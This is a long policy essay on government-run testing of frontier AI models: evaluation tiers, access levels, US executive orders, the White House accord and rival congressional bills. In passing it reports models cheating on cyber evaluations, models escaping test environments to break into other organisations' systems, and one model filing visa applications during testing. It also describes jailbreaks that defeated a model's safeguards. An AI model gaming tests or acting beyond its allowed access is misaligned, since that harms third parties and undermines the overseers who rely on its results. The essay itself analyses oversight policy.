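# Government-run AI safety testing under elected officials: the case for and against

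## What it means for government to run AI safety testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, estimated in June 2026 that there were about five frontier developers. Because these models might help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, developers test them for dangers before release. Outsiders, including private evaluators and civil servants, test them too.

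In government-run testing, public employees design and carry out the tests in a body that the state owns and funds. In November 2023, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute and the US Commerce Department announced an institute of the same name. Britain's was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in 2025 (CAISSI after a further change in 2026). Both bodies test models by agreement with the companies that make them. The dispute, which is most active in the United States, is over whether staff who answer to elected officials should test every frontier model, and whether a company should need the government's permission to release one.

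### What a safety test consists of

A safety test, or evaluation, is a structured trial of whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, and whether its safeguards work. Much of the work measures dangerous capability. In the simplest tests, testers ask a model a fixed set of questions and score the answers. The AI Safety Institute (2024) asked a range of models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Agent trials give the model tools and a goal. In a "capture the flag" task, it must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step cyber-attack simulations from start to finish. Human uplift studies compare people who attempt a task with the model's help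 against others who have only existing tools, such as a search engine.

These methods differ greatly in the time and effort they take, so the AI Security Institute planned to use the quicker ones to decide where the more demanding ones were needed. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, testers do another one to two weeks of manual work. A large jump in capability calls for several weeks of probing by experts, perhaps with an uplift study.

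Other tests try to bypass a model's safeguards, which include training to refuse harmful requests and filters that screen inputs and outputs. When the US institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, its researchers used publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's refusals, to get answers the safeguards should have blocked, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025).

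Testers also check whether a model does harm that nobody asked for, by placing it in a simulated workplace and watching what it does. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that in such simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software or services it relies on, more often than the company's earlier models had. A model's conduct can also distort other measurements. Two months earlier the institute had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score on one of them may partly reflect cheating.

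Finally, testers can examine the developer. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) separates governance audits, which look at how a company identifies and manages risk, from security audits, which look at whether an outsider could steal the model. Brundage and colleagues think testing the model alone is not enough, because a company can cause harm with a system it uses internally and never releases. In this kind of review, testers rely on documents, inspections and interviews with staff.

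What a tester can find depends on what the developer lets the tester touch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to the model into three levels:

- Black-box access lets testers send queries and read outputs. It may include the model's written reasoning, which helps to tell a refusal from a real inability, and a "helpful-only" version that has not had the training to refuse.
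- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and the ability to train the model further on the tester's own data.
- White-box access opens up all the internal computations, so that testers can look for capabilities that no prompt brings out.

Tests of a model's capabilities can start with black-box access, but to find the most it can do, testers need the helpful-only version and the ability to train it further. Otherwise they may mistake a good safeguard for a weak model. To test safeguards, they need to run the model with its filters on and with them off. Tests of the model's conduct benefit most from access to its written reasoning and internals. Each deeper level of access also exposes more of the developer's secrets. For example, a tester who can see the model's word probabilities can work out details of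 its size and design.

Time matters as much as access. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. On the British institute's schedule, that is enough for the automated tier of testing and little more. A government tester who has one week and can only query the model is in the same position as a private one, so the case for public testing depends partly on whether a state would use its authority to get more time and deeper access.

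### Four jobs that one phrase covers

"Government testing" can refer to any of four jobs: setting the standard, running the test, judging what the result means, and acting on that judgment by allowing or blocking the model's release. Setting the standard means choosing which dangers to test for and what result counts as too dangerous.

Researchers divide this work in slightly different ways. Stein and colleagues split an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and treat enforcement as a later matter. Buck, in *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, makes a single division between generating facts and analysing evidence. The skills seem different enough to him that it isn't obvious the same organisation should do both, and he finds it odd that well-known papers on AI auditing combine them. Setting the standard and running the test are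 harder to separate. Whoever writes the 101 microbiology questions, for example, partly decides what counts as "dangerous". Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that developing an evaluation and conducting it sometimes overlap.

In practice, however, testing a model and deciding on its release can be separate jobs. The British institute runs tests and reports the results, but in 2024 it described itself as "not a regulator", declined to label any system safe, and left release decisions to the developers. The US government, by contrast, blocked a model without basing the decision on a systematic test of its own. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export-control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) writes that the order followed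 a tip from another company about a jailbreak, and that the officials who received the tip had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations.

Two company proposals from the same month differ on whether the government could block a release. OpenAI proposed a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse a release. Both proposals give public employees a central place, but the Institute for Security and Technology rightly calls them sharply different answers.

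The table sets out the main arrangements in their pure form.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who runs the test | Who judges the result | Who allows or blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer self-testing | Developer | Developer's staff | Developer | Developer |
| Private evaluators hired by the developer | Developer and evaluator, by contract | Evaluator, with the access the contract gives | Evaluator reports; developer decides what follows | Developer |
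| Private evaluators licensed by the state | The state, or a body whose standards it approves | Licensed evaluator, usually at the developer's expense | Evaluator, under state supervision | Developer, unless the law lets an authority step in |
| Government staff testing by agreement | Government staff for their own tests; developer for its release threshold | Government staff, with the access the developer grants | Government staff advise; developer decides what follows | Developer |
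| Government staff testing with blocking power | Legislature and agency | Government staff, with access the law can compel | Agency | Agency, or the official above it |
| Nationalisation | The state | State employees | The state | The state, as owner |

Real systems combine these arrangements. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) describes developers' own test teams, contracted third parties and state institutes working under voluntary commitments, alongside an EU AI Office with a mandate to evaluate models. The bills before Congress in 2026 combine private evaluators with state powers in other ways.

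Older industries also divide auditing between public and private bodies. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes and found public bodies heavily involved in all stages of aviation safety audits. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and the public body judges only the auditors. Public involvement tended to be greater where possible harm to outsiders was high, the risks were uncertain, checking was costly and the information was sensitive. They therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the critical model tests, especially those that need grey- or white-box access, and that a supervised private market handle governance audits, security audits and black-box tests. Their study records who does what in each industry but does not measure how well these arrangements keep people safe.

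In the last row of the table, as in the wider debate, "government ownership" means that the government owns the testing body, including its laboratory and test sets, and employs its staff. State ownership of the developers is a further step, and one can favour a government-owned testing body while opposing nationalisation of the developers. Nationalisation would undo one of the usual reasons for public testing, which is to separate the tester from the maker. The state would be testing its own product, much as companies do in the first row. Most of the literature sets this possibility aside. Stein and colleagues assume private developers, and Brundage and colleagues mention in a footnote that a developer could be a government, then focus on companies.

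### From the voter to the tester

Supporters of public testing often say that it is accountable. The claim concerns a chain: the links by which voters, through elected officials and their appointees, can direct, correct or remove the people who test. James Madison described such a "chain of dependence" in 1789, running from the lowest officers up to the president and from the president to the community, and the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) relies on the passage. For AI testing in the United States the possible chains look like this:

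- Executive department: voters → president → Secretary of Commerce → head of CAISI → tester
- Independent agency: voters → president and Senate → commissioners with fixed terms → agency staff → tester
- Licensed private evaluator: voters → Congress and president → licensing authority → evaluator's management → tester
- Private evaluator hired by the developer: developer → evaluator's management → tester

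In a government department, officials can give orders to those below them, and a president who dislikes how the testing is going can replace the people in charge of it. Good and bad instructions pass down the same chain of command. In Britain, the chain runs from voters through Parliament to a minister, whose department contains the AI Security Institute.

The law used to deliberately limit the president's control over independent agencies. At the Federal Trade Commission, for example, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in 2025 without alleging any of these. In Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), she defended the old rule, saying that independence lets such boards decide "on the merits, about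 the facts". The Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three on June 29, 2026. The majority argued that freeing officials who wield executive power from the president's control does not make them answer to the people, and often leaves them more subservient to Congress.

*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court treats issuing regulations for private parties, deciding cases in-house and suing in the government's name as executive power. An agency that could forbid a company to release a model would very probably be exercising executive power too, so the president could dismiss its heads at will. It is less clear whether the ruling would cover a body that only tested models and published its findings, because the Court declined to define where executive power ends. On the same day, the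 Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's distinct history, which a new AI agency could hardly claim.

How much power the president has over individual testers is also unsettled. Gillian Metzger, a professor of administrative law at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority named no exception for the civil service rules that shield ordinary federal employees from arbitrary dismissal, though other precedents still protect them.

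The public has less control over a private evaluator. A licensing authority can set conditions and withdraw the licence, but the evaluator's own management hires the testers and assigns their work. Brundage and colleagues want to strengthen this oversight with an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit body that supervises the auditors of listed American companies. The government would give final approval to its standards. Without a licence, the evaluator answers to the developer, which can end the contract, and voters can influence the testers only through the general law.

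### The two cases in brief

One argument for public testing is that a frontier model could harm people who never bought it or agreed to it, and a public tester does not profit from its release. Voters can, at least in principle, remove the officials responsible, which gives those officials' decisions a legitimacy that a contractor's decisions lack. State testers can also draw on classified information about weapons and hostile groups. The AI Security Institute singles out this advantage, and Sexton expects private firms to find it more cumbersome to match.

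One argument against government-run testing is that governments may lack the capacity to do it. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and retain enough specialists or keep up with the industry, and Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing. Another argument is that officials who control releases could favour or punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. A third is that a state that already regulates AI, enforces the law and directs national security would hold most of the power over the technology if it also took over testing.

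## How the US executive branch tests AI models now

In late 2026 the US executive branch tests frontier models only by agreement with the companies that make them. No federal law requires a developer to submit a model before release. The arrangement has developed piecemeal since 2024, and different officials run each part. The Commerce Department, through CAISI, holds the testing agreements. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, decides which models have dangerous cyber capabilities. A White House task force collects safety promises from the heads of the companies.

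### The agreements with CAISI

CAISI signed its first agreements with AI companies in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced one memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. The memoranda would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that they were not legally binding. NIST writes standards and does not regulate, so it could not force a company to keep its agreement.

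The institute was also created by executive order, which President Biden issued in 2023, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, so a later president could change its name and purpose without asking Congress. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems as well. Observers expected a shift from safety to accelerating AI development, but the renamed center kept testing and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

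On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover evaluating models before release, assessing them afterwards and joint research. CAISI had also renegotiated its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and President Trump's AI action plan, according to the press release that Axios quotes.

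The center said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The total is a weak measure of how thorough the testing was because it does not separate quick automated tests from weeks of expert probing.

### Executive Order 14409

While CAISI was signing agreements, the White House was working on its own plan. New models had become very good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic had withheld one of them, Mythos, from the public because of safety concerns. Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models. A person familiar with the matter said in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) that CAISI had to take down its May announcement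 shortly after posting it because the White House's order was still in preparation.

*Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reports that, for several days, the order appeared to have been abandoned after lobbying by Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and by Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models. Trump signed it on June 2.

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns cyber defence. The Congressional Research Service observes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. One of its five sections covers testing, and gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, 60 days to produce a benchmarking process and a framework for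 working with developers.

A classified benchmarking process measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials. Because the category is based on cyber capabilities, it is much narrower than "frontier model" in the usual sense. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but had unremarkable hacking skills would fall outside it. Since the benchmark is secret, outsiders cannot tell what the threshold is.

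Under the framework, a developer can do three things if it chooses:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

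Press accounts, including Axios's, count the 30 days back from public release. In the text of the order, the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which would normally be earlier. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts had periods ranging from 14 to 90 days, and that industry representatives argued the longer timeline would slow their products.

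The framework sets a maximum of 30 calendar days, so a developer that offered the government one week would also be within it. The full 30 days contain about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the European code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

The order does not mention CAISI or assign it a role, though the office has had testing agreements for two years. The three agencies must consult its parent, NIST, along with the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, but an intelligence agency, the NSA, makes the central decision. The reason for that choice is that the NSA knows a great deal about real attacks that it cannot share with a civilian standards body, let alone a private evaluator. The drawback is that the order provides no government testing of biological or chemical risks, or of how models behave when unobserved. That testing remains with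 CAISI, by agreement.

Under the licensing clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as a source of licensing power, but it does not stop them from using powers they hold under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed, the government used one of those powers, export control, to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

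Under another clause, no one has a right to enforce the order in court. The framework must protect a developer's secrets through confidentiality and nondisclosure rules, but a developer whose model leaked from a government computer could not sue under the order. It would have to rely on its own agreement with the agency or on general law.

The 60 days ended on August 1. On August 4, the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

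### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The order addressed what attackers could do with a model. During the summer of 2026, companies disclosed a different problem: models acting on their own during testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed broadly similar incidents. A threshold for cyber capability does not measure whether a company can keep such a model under control.

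Trump's response was an agreement with the companies. On September 29 he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump, in an order of the same day, told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

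1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes what they turn up.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

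The government runs no tests under this accord. Instead, the developer hires an outside auditor to check the company's controls, not to find out how dangerous a model is. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord created no regulatory requirement, though according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

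Five days later Trump announced a follow-up task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). By November CAISI was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

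The Force's first action concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders then warned all the companies that they would not accept late reports, half-hearted fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

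There appears to be no federal duty to report incidents, though the warning sounds like enforcement of one. Until a rule creates that duty, a company that reports late breaks a promise and risks the administration's anger. The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and discussed no new laws or rules. It adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

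In early December the Force and the six companies agreed on dates. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

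The order of the deadlines is also awkward. A company could fully meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. It doesn't need to have the standards that the auditor would check it against until a month later, and it writes those standards itself.

### What binds a developer

The table sets out what each instrument asks of a developer and what legal force it has.

| Instrument | What it asks of a developer | Binding? | Legal authority |
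|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (2024, 2026) | Access to models for testing before and after release | No | The company's consent |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 (June to August 2026) | Early access to models above a secret cyber threshold | No | The president's authority over his own agencies; the company's consent |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, an outside auditor, oversight by the board | No; "morally binding" | None |
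| Super Intelligence Force (October to December 2026) | Prompt reporting of incidents; auditors by December 31 | No | No new law or rule |
| Export-control directive on Fable 5 (June 2026) | Suspension of access to one model | Yes | Export-control law |

The CAISI agreements and the accord do not cover all the same companies. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the companies in the CAISI announcements of 2024 and May 2026.

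Only the table's row on stopping a model describes a power with legal force. Officials can currently halt a model they have never examined, but a developer can decline to let them examine it. The executive branch therefore has firmer legal authority to block models than to test them, which is close to the reverse of what most advocates of public testing want.

### The claim that prior approval already exists

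Some observers think it is misleading to call the current testing voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and says in a parenthesis that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. It gives no evidence for this there. If the claim is right, the US already has licensing in practice, and the main question is whether to write it into law.

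The claim has some merit. According to PYMNTS, the White House resisted attempts to widen access to Anthropic's Mythos, and senior officials, including the chief of staff and the Treasury secretary, joined discussions about the model. If a company holds back a wider release because the White House objects, the objection has worked as a refusal. The framework also lets officials help choose who receives a covered model early. And since June every developer has known that the government can shut down a model after release, so a prudent company would want to hear in advance that officials have no objection.

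But prior approval ordinarily means that a model may not be released until an authority approves it. No public document contains such a rule, and the June order disclaims one. The Fable 5 case is also a poor fit. The model had already been through safety evaluations, but they gave Anthropic no protection when the government intervened. Under a licensing system, they would have given it some, or at least a procedure that the government had to follow before withdrawing permission.

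The administration's power over releases is more accurately described as an informal veto than as licensing. A licensing authority has to publish criteria, decide by a deadline and usually give reasons that a court can review. An informal veto has no such limits, so it can be quicker but also more arbitrary. It also depends on officials taking an interest, so a company whose model attracts no attention in the White House may release it without asking anybody. Hashim and colleagues are right that the government has a say over some releases, but a licensing law would do much more than formalise the current arrangement.

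This judgment could be wrong, because the framework is secret and its terms may commit participating companies to wait for an answer. A company could still avoid that commitment by not joining.

### Whether the president could compel testing

The administration might one day want to make testing compulsory without waiting for Congress, but Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argue that the president lacks the authority to compel vetting.

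The legal argument for their conclusion is that an executive order instructs the officials under the president, and binds a private company only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president power over that company. The leading precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Truman argued that national defence required the seizure, but the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthened the president's control over the people who run federal agencies but did not expand what those agencies may demand of a company.

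Executive Order 14409 is consistent with that view. It assigns duties only to officials and cites no statute that would let an agency demand a model. Trump issued it under the standard formula, "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", and it cites the US Code only to define national security systems and to list crimes that prosecutors should pursue.

Supporters of mandatory vetting can reply that Congress has already passed laws that could authorise it. One candidate is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct and survey industries important to defence, and that Congress must renew periodically. Biden used it in his 2023 order to make developers of the most powerful models report the results of their own safety tests. The order is a limited precedent because it did not require developers to hand over their models or wait for permission.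 Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, so developers had a greater federal duty to disclose in 2024 than they have now.

Export control is the stronger candidate, because the government has used it to stop a model. The law covers transfers of technology abroad and to foreign nationals, which can be enough to halt an entire service if it has users all over the world. But export control is a poor basis for routine testing. A developer that served only Americans might escape it, and Congress designed it to control who receives a technology, with no procedure for deciding whether the technology is safe.

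Two further doctrines favour Ball and Frazier. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides questions of great economic and political importance. Whether to require vetting of every frontier model would very likely be such a question, and a court would probably not find clear authorisation in a statute about defence supplies or exports. On free speech, a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export licences for encryption software, that the First Amendment protects computer source code. How far that reasoning extends to a trained model is uncertain, but a developer who wanted to publish one would certainly raise it.

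Ball and Frazier appear to be right about a general testing requirement. Their position is weaker in an emergency involving a single model, because courts tend to defer more to the executive then and the government has a statute it can cite.

Supporters of mandatory vetting can accept all of this. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the most prominent supporters, starts from the same premise. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes her as saying that no federal law governs how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems, and that "no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong". Ball and Frazier treat this missing authority as a limit on the president, while Trahan wants Congress to supply it. The two positions are compatible, because Congress could create a testing regime even if the president cannot create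 one alone. According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is one of three bills that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

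## Who would test and who could block a release under the rival bills

Trahan's bill is one of several attempts to give a federal agency the authority she says is missing. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each drafted a plan. None of the bills is law. Unpassed bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after January 3, 2027, when Democrats take control.

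All three bills rely on a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ on whether public employees or private bodies run the tests, and on whether a company may launch on schedule if no official has made a decision by then.

### Government testers inside the companies

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act comes closest to government-run testing. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline in November and draft text on December 2. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

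The sponsors base their case for covering internal use on the summer's incidents, in which models got out of test environments before anyone had bought them. A testing rule that applied only at release would have missed those incidents. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies' systems. Maloy says, more mildly, that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use.

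Beyond testing, the draft would let CAISI require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. An official could then slow down a developer whose models had passed every test. The argument for this power is that one model's test results may be a poor guide to the next model if models are improving themselves quickly. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give companies a reason to take care even if evaluators missed a danger or noticed it too late.

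Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills, but their main criticism is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but if Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the evaluators would not begin work until September 2028. Until then the government would have a clear power to stop a model but no guaranteed way to examine one, which is roughly its position now. Some delay is hard to avoid because the government would first need to write standards and hire people to apply them.

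Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI's technical capacity but sees no need to put it in charge of regulation. CAISI could supply methods that both industry and government respect, while other officials handled licensing and enforcement. King was writing about an earlier bill, but his argument also counts against the SAFE design. SAFE would make CAISI both a technical centre and a regulator with power over the speed of development, and companies might become more guarded about what they let its staff see.

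### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require the regulator's approval before an AI system is released but leave the testing to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers under a public scheme. Schiff (2026) had already argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and for a law requiring every company to have them.

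MONITOR would give the government the strongest control over release but would not have it run the tests. An official would have to approve or refuse a model based largely on someone else's report. A regulator with few technical staff might struggle to tell a thorough report from a superficial one.

Because MONITOR requires prior approval, it also lets officials block a model simply by delaying, whereas under the other proposals the release would go ahead. Supporters can point out that a mistaken release may be impossible to undo, especially if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to copy. Opponents can reply that a hostile or overworked regulator could hold back a product for months without having to justify a refusal. A company could at least sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. A court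 can order an agency to stop delaying unreasonably and can overturn an arbitrary refusal, though it would not normally make its own judgment of how dangerous the model is.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a requirement that looks similar but works differently. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing program in the Energy Department, whose national laboratories design nuclear weapons and are used to classified work. Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reports that the program would include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and would facilitate third-party evaluations. Developers would receive the results as feedback, and the Energy Secretary would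 use them to help develop a permanent evaluation framework.

The bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced system unless they took part in the testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. But the test has no pass mark, so a company that handed over its model and cooperated could release it whatever the testers found, at least until Congress adopted the permanent framework.

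The bill would require the Energy Department to develop options for government oversight, including "potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. It would not itself nationalise any company, but it shows that at least two senators were willing to have officials consider state ownership of developers.

Other senators have published less detail. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report of a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, give AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable precautions (a "duty of care"), and override state AI laws.

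Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released six principles in October. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set the standards, the government and third parties would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. A committee aide suggested dividing the tests by subject. Government staff with national security expertise might test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside specialists might test whether AI agents deceive their operators. The principles leave enforcement for later negotiation. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, has said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and a federal standard to address the "patchwork of state laws". The term "independent judges" suggests outside assessors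 more than a government laboratory, but it doesn't specify who would appoint them or whether they could block a release.

### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act has gone through three versions. The first was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in June 2026. In July they introduced a shorter bill under the FRONTIER name. Trahan later revised that bill, and Obernolte was not a formal sponsor of the revision.

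Under the June draft, CAISI would license the IVOs, receive $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, and be allowed to pay technical experts above normal government rates, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the Great American AI Act. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction against a company that broke the rules. The July bill moved the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and gave the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to halt a model.

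Under the July bill, a developer's duties depend on its size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of that bill describes three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier before it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents.
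- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor each year to check that it does.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its safety practices are good enough.

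*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts about five companies in the top tier. King compares the difference between an audit and an IVO assessment to marking an essay. A marker can quickly see that a student has answered the question, but needs much longer to judge whether the argument is sound.

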